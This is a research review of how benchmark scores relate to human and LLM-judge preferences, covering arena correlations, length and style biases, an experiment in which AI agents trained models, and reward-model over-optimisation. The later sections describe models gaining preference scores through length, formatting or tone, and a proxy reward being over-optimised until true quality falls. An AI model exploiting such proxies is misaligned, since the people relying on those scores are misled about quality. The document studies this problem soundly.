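In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences with benchmark scores for four of Meta's older Llama 2 chat models. The models had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and all had gone through SFT and RLHF. At least three paid annotators judged the models' answers against GPT-3.5's in each of 11,291 single-turn comparisons and 2,081 longer conversations. The team then correlated these judgments, in 55 categories, with scores on 160 benchmarks, counting many subsets separately.

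Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and annotators' preferences were strong. HellaSwag, ARC and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology, tracked those preferences especially well. On safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, the models with better benchmark scores did worse with the annotators. Preferences on language help, such as making a sentence friendlier, and on open question answering showed little relation to most benchmark scores.

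Four models provide only limited evidence, however. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will match exactly about once in 24 tries, and this study has 8,800 pairs of rankings. The small number of models also explains why Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations. Four models can never yield more than three dimensions, because subtracting the average from four scores leaves only three independent numbers.

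The bigger problem is that the models come from one family and differ mainly in size. Larger models in a family tend to do better at most things, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common. This also makes prediction look easier than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a regression to three of the models and predicted the annotators' scores for the fourth, usually with good accuracy. When the fourth model is one of the middle sizes, this is close to interpolating between its neighbours. They caution against over-interpreting the result. Since all four models had received the same kind of tuning, the study also does not show how a change in tuning affects either score.

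Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight top-performing models on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena, and LiveBench and HELM, two leaderboards that score answers against known solutions.

| Leaderboards | What the pair compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Known answers with known answers | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | LLM judge with human votes | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | Known answers with human votes | 0.68 |
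| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | Known answers with human votes | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | Known answers with LLM judge | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | Known answers with LLM judge | 0.40 |

Leaderboards of the same type agree more closely than leaderboards of different types. Human votes also agree more closely with the known-answer tests than the LLM judge's verdicts do, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the judge rather than from people's preferences. With only eight models, though, a correlation below about 0.7 could be due to chance, so the order of the last four rows is uncertain.

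These figures also depend heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Rank correlation, written ρ, compares only the order of the models. The group notes that models released years apart will fall in a similar order on almost any benchmark, whereas the order of recent models can vary more. Eight top models are a narrow set, so we should expect their rankings to correlate less than those of a sample that runs from poor models to excellent ones.

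### What a benchmark lead is worth in votes

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how often a better-scoring model wins a comparison, which a correlation doesn't measure. It uses 128,317 English-language Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025, involving 105 models, and measures capability with an index that averages up to seven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. Ten more points on the index were associated with an advantage of 0.12 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons.

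That figure holds the accuracy and style of the answers fixed, which removes much of the reason a better model would win. Without that adjustment, a ten-point lead gives an advantage of 0.25, or a win rate of about 56%, which is still hard to notice in a single comparison. A large lead is easier to notice. By the same estimate, a model near the top of the sample, at 63 points, would beat one near the bottom, at 25 points, about 72% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues treat these numbers as descriptive, not as the effect of raising a benchmark score, because better-scoring models also differ in other ways, such as how much training they received for conversation.

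A small lead has little effect on users' votes partly because the quality of each model's answers varies so much. Fradkin and colleagues had another language model grade the factual accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' average grades accounted for only 9% of the variance, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. Users also reacted more to large errors than to small ones. With style and model held equal, an answer graded 10 beat one graded 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer graded 7 beat one graded 3 73% of the time. A benchmark gain that comes from making good answers slightly better may therefore have little effect on votes.

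Users also disagree with one another. In a simulation, Fradkin and colleagues picked whichever of ten models' answers best fit each user's estimated tastes. The picks had a predicted win rate of 65% against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the chosen models averaged 63 on a benchmark index and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranks models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. On average, these individual rankings had a correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 by the Bradley–Terry method and 0.43 by Elo, the chess rating system. Much of this disagreement must be noise, because a single user casts few votes relative to the number of models, and the gap between the two averages shows how much the result depends on the method. Still, an arena rating averages over people who want different things, and no benchmark could match all of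 their preferences.

Agreement also depends on whether a benchmark tests what the voters need. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, reports that Basque benchmarks correlated with arena rankings at more than 0.80. The correlation was especially strong for tests originally written in Basque rather than translated from English. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average, and some English and Spanish ones had large negative correlations, because models that improved in Basque tended to get worse in the other languages. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar correlation of 0.86 between scores on Estonian exam questions and people's ratings for instruction-tuned models available in March 2025.

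### Ten agents and one base model

Testing whether changes in benchmark scores and preference ratings agree requires measuring the same models both ways. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in September and October 2026 with ten models that all started from the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

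The trainers were ten frontier models working as AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for calls to models. They chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version without human direction. Their instructions were to produce the strongest model possible, with no benchmark specified.

Huang and colleagues then ran the ten finished models on 20 benchmarks, 16 of capability and four of safety. They expressed a model's score on each test as progress from the base model (0) to NVIDIA's own chat version (100):

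$$\text{progress} = 100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{base model's score}}{\text{NVIDIA version's score}-\text{base model's score}}$$

A model's overall progress is its median progress across the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's version leads the base model by more than ten points. To measure human preferences, Huang and colleagues ran their own version of Chatbot Arena at a conference and online. After checks for careless voting, the ratings in this first stage are based on 795 votes.

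Benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 across the ten models, or 0.72 after adjusting for length and formatting. The correlation varied widely between tests. It was highest for WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), where an LLM judge assesses chat answers, and was also high for SciCode, a scientific programming test (0.82), and GPQA (0.77). Competition mathematics scores showed no clear relation to human ratings, with correlations of 0.10 for AIME and −0.30 for HMMT, a similar contest.

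The model trained by the agent Muse Spark 1.3 shows how benchmark and preference rankings can disagree. It scored 66.7% on AIME, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's version with its reasoning mode off, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. The agent had trained it on long chains of reasoning, which helped with hard problems. But in 8.6% of its arena answers, the reasoning used up the length limit, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while people judge whole answers to their own questions.

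The mix of questions also matters. Only about 12% of the visitors' questions concerned mathematics, and few people ask olympiad-level problems on a chat site. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) gives a similar explanation for results on Chatbot Arena, where the ratings of 13 models correlated strongly with GSM8K scores but only weakly with GPQA scores. Under that explanation, voters would value the skills GPQA tests, but their prompts seldom require them.

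### Further training with users' votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model, with the other model's name removed. It had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. Huang and colleagues then repeated the benchmarks and opened a new arena. No comparison paired an old version with a new one, so the team measured each model's rating relative to NVIDIA's version, which was in both arenas.

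The table gives each model's first-stage result, with the second-stage change in brackets. The ratings are adjusted for length and formatting.

| Agent | Last training step in Stage 1 | Use of the votes in Stage 2 | Benchmark progress | Rating relative to NVIDIA's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | DPO | Imitation of answers it rewrote | 76 (+11) | +1 (+6) |
| Grok 4.7 | DPO-style | Preference pairs | 47 (−1) | −56 (+10) |
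| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | DPO | Preference pairs | 42 (+4) | −69 (−14) |
| GLM-5.3 | DPO | Imitation of preferred answers | 52 (−2) | −70 (+9) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | SFT | No training on them | 57 (−18) | −92 (+68) |
| Kimi K3 | DPO | Preference pairs | 35 (0) | −112 (−13) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | SimPO | Preference pairs | 41 (+3) | −113 (+45) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | SFT | Imitation of preferred answers | 45 (+3) | −156 (+60) |
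| Step 5 Preview | SFT | Imitation of preferred answers | 32 (+1) | −160 (+98) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | SFT | Imitation of preferred answers | 41 (+4) | −207 (+172) |

Eight models came closer to NVIDIA's version in the ratings, with a median gain of 28 points. Benchmark progress rose in six, with a median change of 2 points. The changes in the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.19, so a model's gain in the ratings did not usefully predict the change in its benchmark scores.

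The DeepSeek-trained model made by far the largest gain in ratings. Leaving style differences aside, its expected win rate against NVIDIA's version rose from about 23% to 45%, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. Its median answer grew from a very short 61 tokens to 508. Longer answers don't fully explain such gains, since the Step-trained model gained 98 rating points with answers no longer than before. The Astra-trained model had the largest benchmark gain, mainly from better instruction following on IFBench, but its rating barely changed.

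In the MiniMax-trained model, the benchmark score and the preference rating moved sharply in opposite directions. Much of the 18-point benchmark loss came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring program reads. On GPQA, 1,435 of the model's 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, up from 80. A person reading those answers might not mind the missing line. But formatting doesn't account for all of the decline, because the model's IFBench score also fell, from 25.0% to 16.3%, and it gave much more help with harmful requests than before.

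Across the ten models, scores rose on the tests closest to conversation. The median gain was 6 points on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, 5 on IFBench and 4 on Arena-Hard. Scores fell by 4 points on SciCode, 3 on SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many subjects) and 2 on MMLU-Pro. These shifts are small, but they are what one would expect from training on chat feedback and resemble Feuer and colleagues' results with DPO.

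### How much ten models can show

With ten models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.65 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The first-stage correlation of 0.73 is significant, but −0.19 is far too small, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.7 to 0.5. The experiment therefore found no evidence that gains in votes and gains on benchmarks go together, but it can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

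The correlation is hard to estimate because most of the changes were small or uncertain. Eight of the ten models moved by 4 points or less in benchmark progress, and noise can easily reorder differences that small. The correlation is still close to zero without the MiniMax-trained model, which had the one large loss. In the human ratings, only the DeepSeek-trained model has 95% intervals that don't overlap between the two arenas. The rating of NVIDIA's version in the first arena is also uncertain, with an interval from 990 to 1,200, because that version joined only on the third day. An error in that rating would shift all ten gaps by the same amount. This wouldn't affect the correlation between the changes, but it makes the count of eight improved models less certain, since three of the eight gained ten points or less.

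After the second stage, the correlation between the levels of the two scores was also lower, at 0.30 instead of 0.72. This drop doesn't prove that training on votes made benchmarks and preferences diverge, because with samples of ten it could be chance. The gap between the best- and worst-rated of the ten models also shrank from 208 points to 132. A narrower range by itself tends to weaken a correlation. Huang and colleagues add that the agents had extra time and computing as well as feedback, and that the second arena was a separate one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

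In the first stage, six agents finished with DPO or a similar method and four used only SFT. The six preference-tuned models averaged 84 rating points more than the other four, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. The two groups' median benchmark progress was almost the same (44.5 against 43). We would expect this if preference tuning mostly affects how much people like the answers. But this was not an experiment on preference tuning, and the agents also differed in their data, settings and skill, any of which could explain the difference.

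In the second stage, nine agents ran some form of preference tuning, but only four turned the visitors' votes into preference pairs. Two of those four agents' models gained in the ratings and two fell slightly. The four models trained instead to imitate the preferred answers all gained, three of them by 60 points or more. That is weak evidence for imitation, because those three had started at the bottom of the table and had the most obvious faults to fix.

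The before-and-after DPO experiments on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are better evidence about preference tuning itself, because they keep the earlier training stages fixed. In these experiments too, when preference scores rose, benchmark scores rose for some models and fell for others.

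## How much of a preference win comes from length, formatting and tone?

If preference tuning mostly changes how answers look and sound, a model's win rate can rise while its benchmark scores stay the same. In some early experiments, length accounted for nearly all of the measured gain. In recent arena votes, each feature of presentation changes the odds of winning only slightly, but together they can reorder a leaderboard.

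### Length in early preference tuning

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared 7-billion-parameter Llama models before and after RLHF on three preference datasets. Answers were longer after training on all three. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group had to come from something other than length.

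They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close its length was to a target, such as 156 tokens. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the tuned models' answers with the SFT model's.

| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
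|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people's choices between answers to general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a heavier KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the figure was 15%. But the reward model had evidently learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

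Training on length alone did more than add words. On WebGPT, the resulting model won almost as often as one trained with ordinary RLHF, though its answers were about half as long, averaging 118 tokens. Sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers.

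DPO also produced long answers, even though it has no separate reward model that could favour them. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) applied it to Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In one of their data sets, HH-RLHF, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the other, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, made them longer still.

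Park and colleagues then subtracted a small penalty for each token from the reward, a method called R-DPO. This kept answers much closer to their original length. They also compared R-DPO models with ordinary DPO models that used a larger β to keep answers to the same average length. With GPT-4 as judge, the R-DPO models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries. Preference tuning had therefore taught the models something besides length. The same seems to be true in the RSI Arena experiment, where one model gained 98 rating points without writing longer answers.

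Newer reward models don't all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the long one, but only 50% when it was the short one. Four newer models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, did better when the correct solution was short (75% to 85%) than when it was long (56% to 71%). Training a language model against one of these four could make its answers shorter.

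### A win rate at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much a judge's preference for longer answers could distort a win rate. The original AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, so GPT-4 Turbo itself scores 50% by default. Its score rose to 64.3% when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

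Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. They begin by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\varphi_m\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers model m to the opponent b on prompt x, and θ_m − θ_b is m's general advantage over b. The lengths of the two answers are ℓ_m and ℓ_b, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ_m measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on m. The last term accounts for differences between prompts, where d_x is how hard the prompt is for the opponent and the ψ values describe how each model's results depend on that difficulty.

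The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. An answer that is one standard deviation longer gets 76% of the largest possible length effect, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 96%.

The length-controlled win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts. Controlling for length narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the opponent's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

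Correcting for length also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This suggests that GPT-4 rewarded length more than human voters did. The higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected score measures ability better, because Arena ratings are also preference ratings and could reflect voters' taste for length.

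Length can still affect the win rate after this correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a tuned Llama 3 8B model whose length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The correction sets a term in a regression to zero but leaves the answers unchanged, and an answer that is too short may leave out something that would have improved its rating.

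### Style control in arenas

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to people's votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_f w_f z_f\right)$$

θ_A and θ_B are the two models' adjusted ratings, z_f is the difference between their answers in style feature f, and w_f is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then rescales the result so that weights are comparable. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

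Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). If models A and B are equally good by this measure and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A wins with probability σ(0.249), or 56%.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer but formatted the same way. A 60% win rate corresponds to log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a win rate of 54%. In arena points, A's lead shrinks from about 70 to 27.

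The adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting but were otherwise unchanged. Nobody has observed most of those comparisons. The estimate also relies on each feature having the same weight for every model and prompt, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model.

In 2024, LMSYS's adjustment for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The weights for individual features are less certain than the overall effect, because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

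Fradkin and colleagues also found that voters preferred longer answers when they controlled for accuracy in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. When two answers were judged equally accurate and were otherwise similar in style, one that was longer by a standard deviation won 60% of the time. That advantage was slightly bigger than the one a fully accurate answer had over an answer graded 7 out of 10, though larger errors mattered more than this difference in length. Users disagreed much more about formatting. Adding a table raised the win rate to 54% for a typical user, but 42% of users preferred the answer without one.

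### Tone

*Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to Arena's ranking adjustment. A Gemini model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

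Raw win rates mix the effect of a cheerful tone with the effects of everything else cheerful models do. Arena's regression still showed a strong effect of positive tone after controlling for which model wrote the answer. Fradkin and colleagues also controlled for accuracy, length and formatting, and found almost no effect, with a positive tone raising the win rate to only about 51%. The two analyses used different votes and different definitions of tone, so they don't settle how much a positive tone helps. The smaller estimate suggests that much of a cheerful answer's apparent advantage may come from its other qualities.

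### What LLM judges penalise

An LLM judge can respond to style more strongly than people do. Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately before giving an overall verdict. The models they tested were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B, and the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in versions from 2023 and 2024.

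Across the models, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge that likes an answer overall may give it high marks on everything, so these correlations don't show that the judges decided on style alone. Feuer and colleagues' own analysis of 12,000 ratings by GPT-4o supports this explanation, since correctness, completeness and style scores mostly rose and fell together.

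Their other experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers. They took all the answers from their top-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B tuned with DPO, and altered them in one way at a time. The researchers inserted a factual error into each answer by hand, while GPT-4o mini made the stylistic changes and judged the results. The factual errors lowered the model's score by 13%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm. Making the answers as short as possible reduced the score by 63%, and making their vocabulary repetitive reduced it by 8%.

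These figures probably understate how much weight the judge gave to truth. Each answer got only one error, which could be a single bad line in a long reply. In a published example about building a chatbot, the only change was a bullet point advising against putting data in a consistent format. The sarcastic version differed in almost every line, because the instructions were to be as rude and jeering as possible and to try to annoy the reader. The judge's instructions also asked for a friendly tone, so it was right to mark sarcasm down. The short versions had lost explanations and tips, so part of their 63% loss may be due to missing content.

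Even so, if a judge takes off only 13% when every answer contains a substantial error, developers have little incentive to remove errors. Cosmetic additions did not always raise scores, though. Adding lists of references to another model's answers cut that model's score by nearly half, and the judge often labeled the references unnecessary.

Feuer and colleagues warn against applying their results to all LLM judges, since they used only one benchmark. They also didn't have people rate the altered answers, so we don't know how much voters would have marked down the same errors or sarcasm.

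In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested somewhat newer judges on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table gives the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one. Zero means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

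| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judge models strongly preferred formatted answers, but only three preferred longer ones. The other two slightly preferred shorter answers, though with about 50 pairs in the length test, this could be chance. The judges evidently treat length that adds something differently from length alone, since all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time in a separate check where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of it.

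Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. GPT-4o was close to the human figure, at 53%. The human sample is small, but the gap between people and those four judges is large enough to suggest that tuning a model on such a judge's preferences would teach it to use more formatting than people want.

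All five judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, and Soumik did not repeat the comparison between false statements and an unpleasant tone. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites other recent work in which judges gave stable verdicts when edits were irrelevant but also missed some edits that mattered. Feuer and colleagues' concern about errors therefore still applies, though the 13% figure comes from one older judge.

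### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

The most detailed recent analysis of human votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It examines 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and ranks 116 models. It uses the same kind of adjusted Bradley–Terry model as LMSYS, but adds measures of language such as readability and vocabulary variety.

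They measured word variety with the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which is the number of different words in a stretch of 50 consecutive words, divided by 50 and averaged over every such stretch in the answer. MATTR barely depends on the answer's length, unlike a count of different words in the whole answer.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after controlling for the models and the other features. The last column converts this into the answer's expected win rate against an otherwise evenly matched rival.

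| Feature | Change in odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary (MATTR) | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

These associations are weak predictors of any single vote. Zilinskas and colleagues' figure for length isn't comparable with the larger one from Chatbot Arena in 2024, because they standardised the plain difference in length, while LMSYS used the relative difference. The model Zilinskas and colleagues used also includes the ratio of different words to all words in an answer. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, so it accounts for part of the association between length and winning. The results for bold text and MATTR changed least when they added or removed other features.

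An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the user voted after one question, but only 3.1% after several. The figure for MATTR, a measure of vocabulary diversity, hardly changed. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference for bold text doesn't prove that reading more makes people discount formatting.

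Small advantages can still reorder a leaderboard because a model's style affects nearly every vote it receives or loses. An 11% rise in the odds of winning adds about 18 rating points, and the effects of several features can add up. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The broad order still stayed the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the ratings before and after adjustment.

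### Does adjustment remove bias or quality?

A longer answer may win because it explains more, and headings may help a reader find what matters. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then remove some of the credit for better reasoning.

The regression can't tell these cases apart. Suppose that t is the advantage voters give to length for its own sake, and c is the advantage of the fuller content that tends to come with it. If nothing else in the model measures content, the weight for length is approximately

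$$w_{\text{length}} = t + c$$

and the adjustment removes both parts. Chatbot Arena's 0.249 could be pure taste for length, pure completeness or any mixture of the two. Fradkin and colleagues narrow the possibilities a little, because length still helped when they held accuracy fixed. But an answer can be accurate and still leave out something useful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of LLM judges that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the additional information in them.

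The French votes are ambiguous in the same way. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers tended to have higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Good models may format more because clear structure is part of a good answer, or the formatting itself may have led people to rate them higher.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore checked the rankings against outside benchmarks. If adjustment mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests where presentation earns no points. The table shows rank correlations between each benchmark and three versions of the French ranking.

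| Benchmark | Models in common | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
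| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with every benchmark, and the full adjustment lowered it with six of the seven. None of these changes is statistically significant. The seven results are also weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be, because many of the same models appear in several rows and the Epoch index itself combines many benchmarks. The comparison gives no evidence that adjusted rankings measure capability better, but it doesn't show that they measure it worse.

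By contrast, adjusting the French ranking for formatting raised its correlation with all four versions of the LMArena ranking that Zilinskas and colleagues tried. The increases were small, between 0.01 and 0.07, and could also be due to chance.

The benchmark comparison also leaves out some large changes in rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but neither model was among the 38 that Zilinskas and colleagues could match to the Epoch index.

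They recommend that arenas publish both rankings and test formatting directly by randomly adding or removing it while keeping the content the same. If the version with bold text still won more often, the bold text would be the cause. If the advantage disappeared, the models that use more bold text would have been winning for other reasons.

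## What happens when a preference score is optimised too hard?

When most answers are short, the longer ones are often better because they explain more. A reward model trained on such answers may learn that length is always good, and it will then give high scores to very long answers that nobody wants to read. The error does little harm until a language model is trained to maximise that score and starts writing such answers.

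*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this example to explain over-optimisation, which means raising a proxy score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In preference tuning, it happens mainly because of the shift in answers introduced earlier, as training moves the model away from the answers that the judges compared.

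### Gao's scaling curves

Tracking over-optimisation requires a measure of true quality throughout training, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked the gold score during training.

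They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model stays the same, writes n answers to each prompt, and the proxy picks its favourite. Best-of-n also changes which answers come out, and its KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking from 150 answers gives a divergence of about 4, and picking from 22,000 gives about 9.

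With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

A larger α makes the initial rise faster, and a larger β makes the gains run out sooner. The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, the model loses everything it gained at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

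The table shows both curves for illustrative constants: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 36 | 6 | – | 1.45 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
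| 225 | 15 | – | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 0.02 |

The last four rows have no best-of-n score because even a divergence of 16 would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

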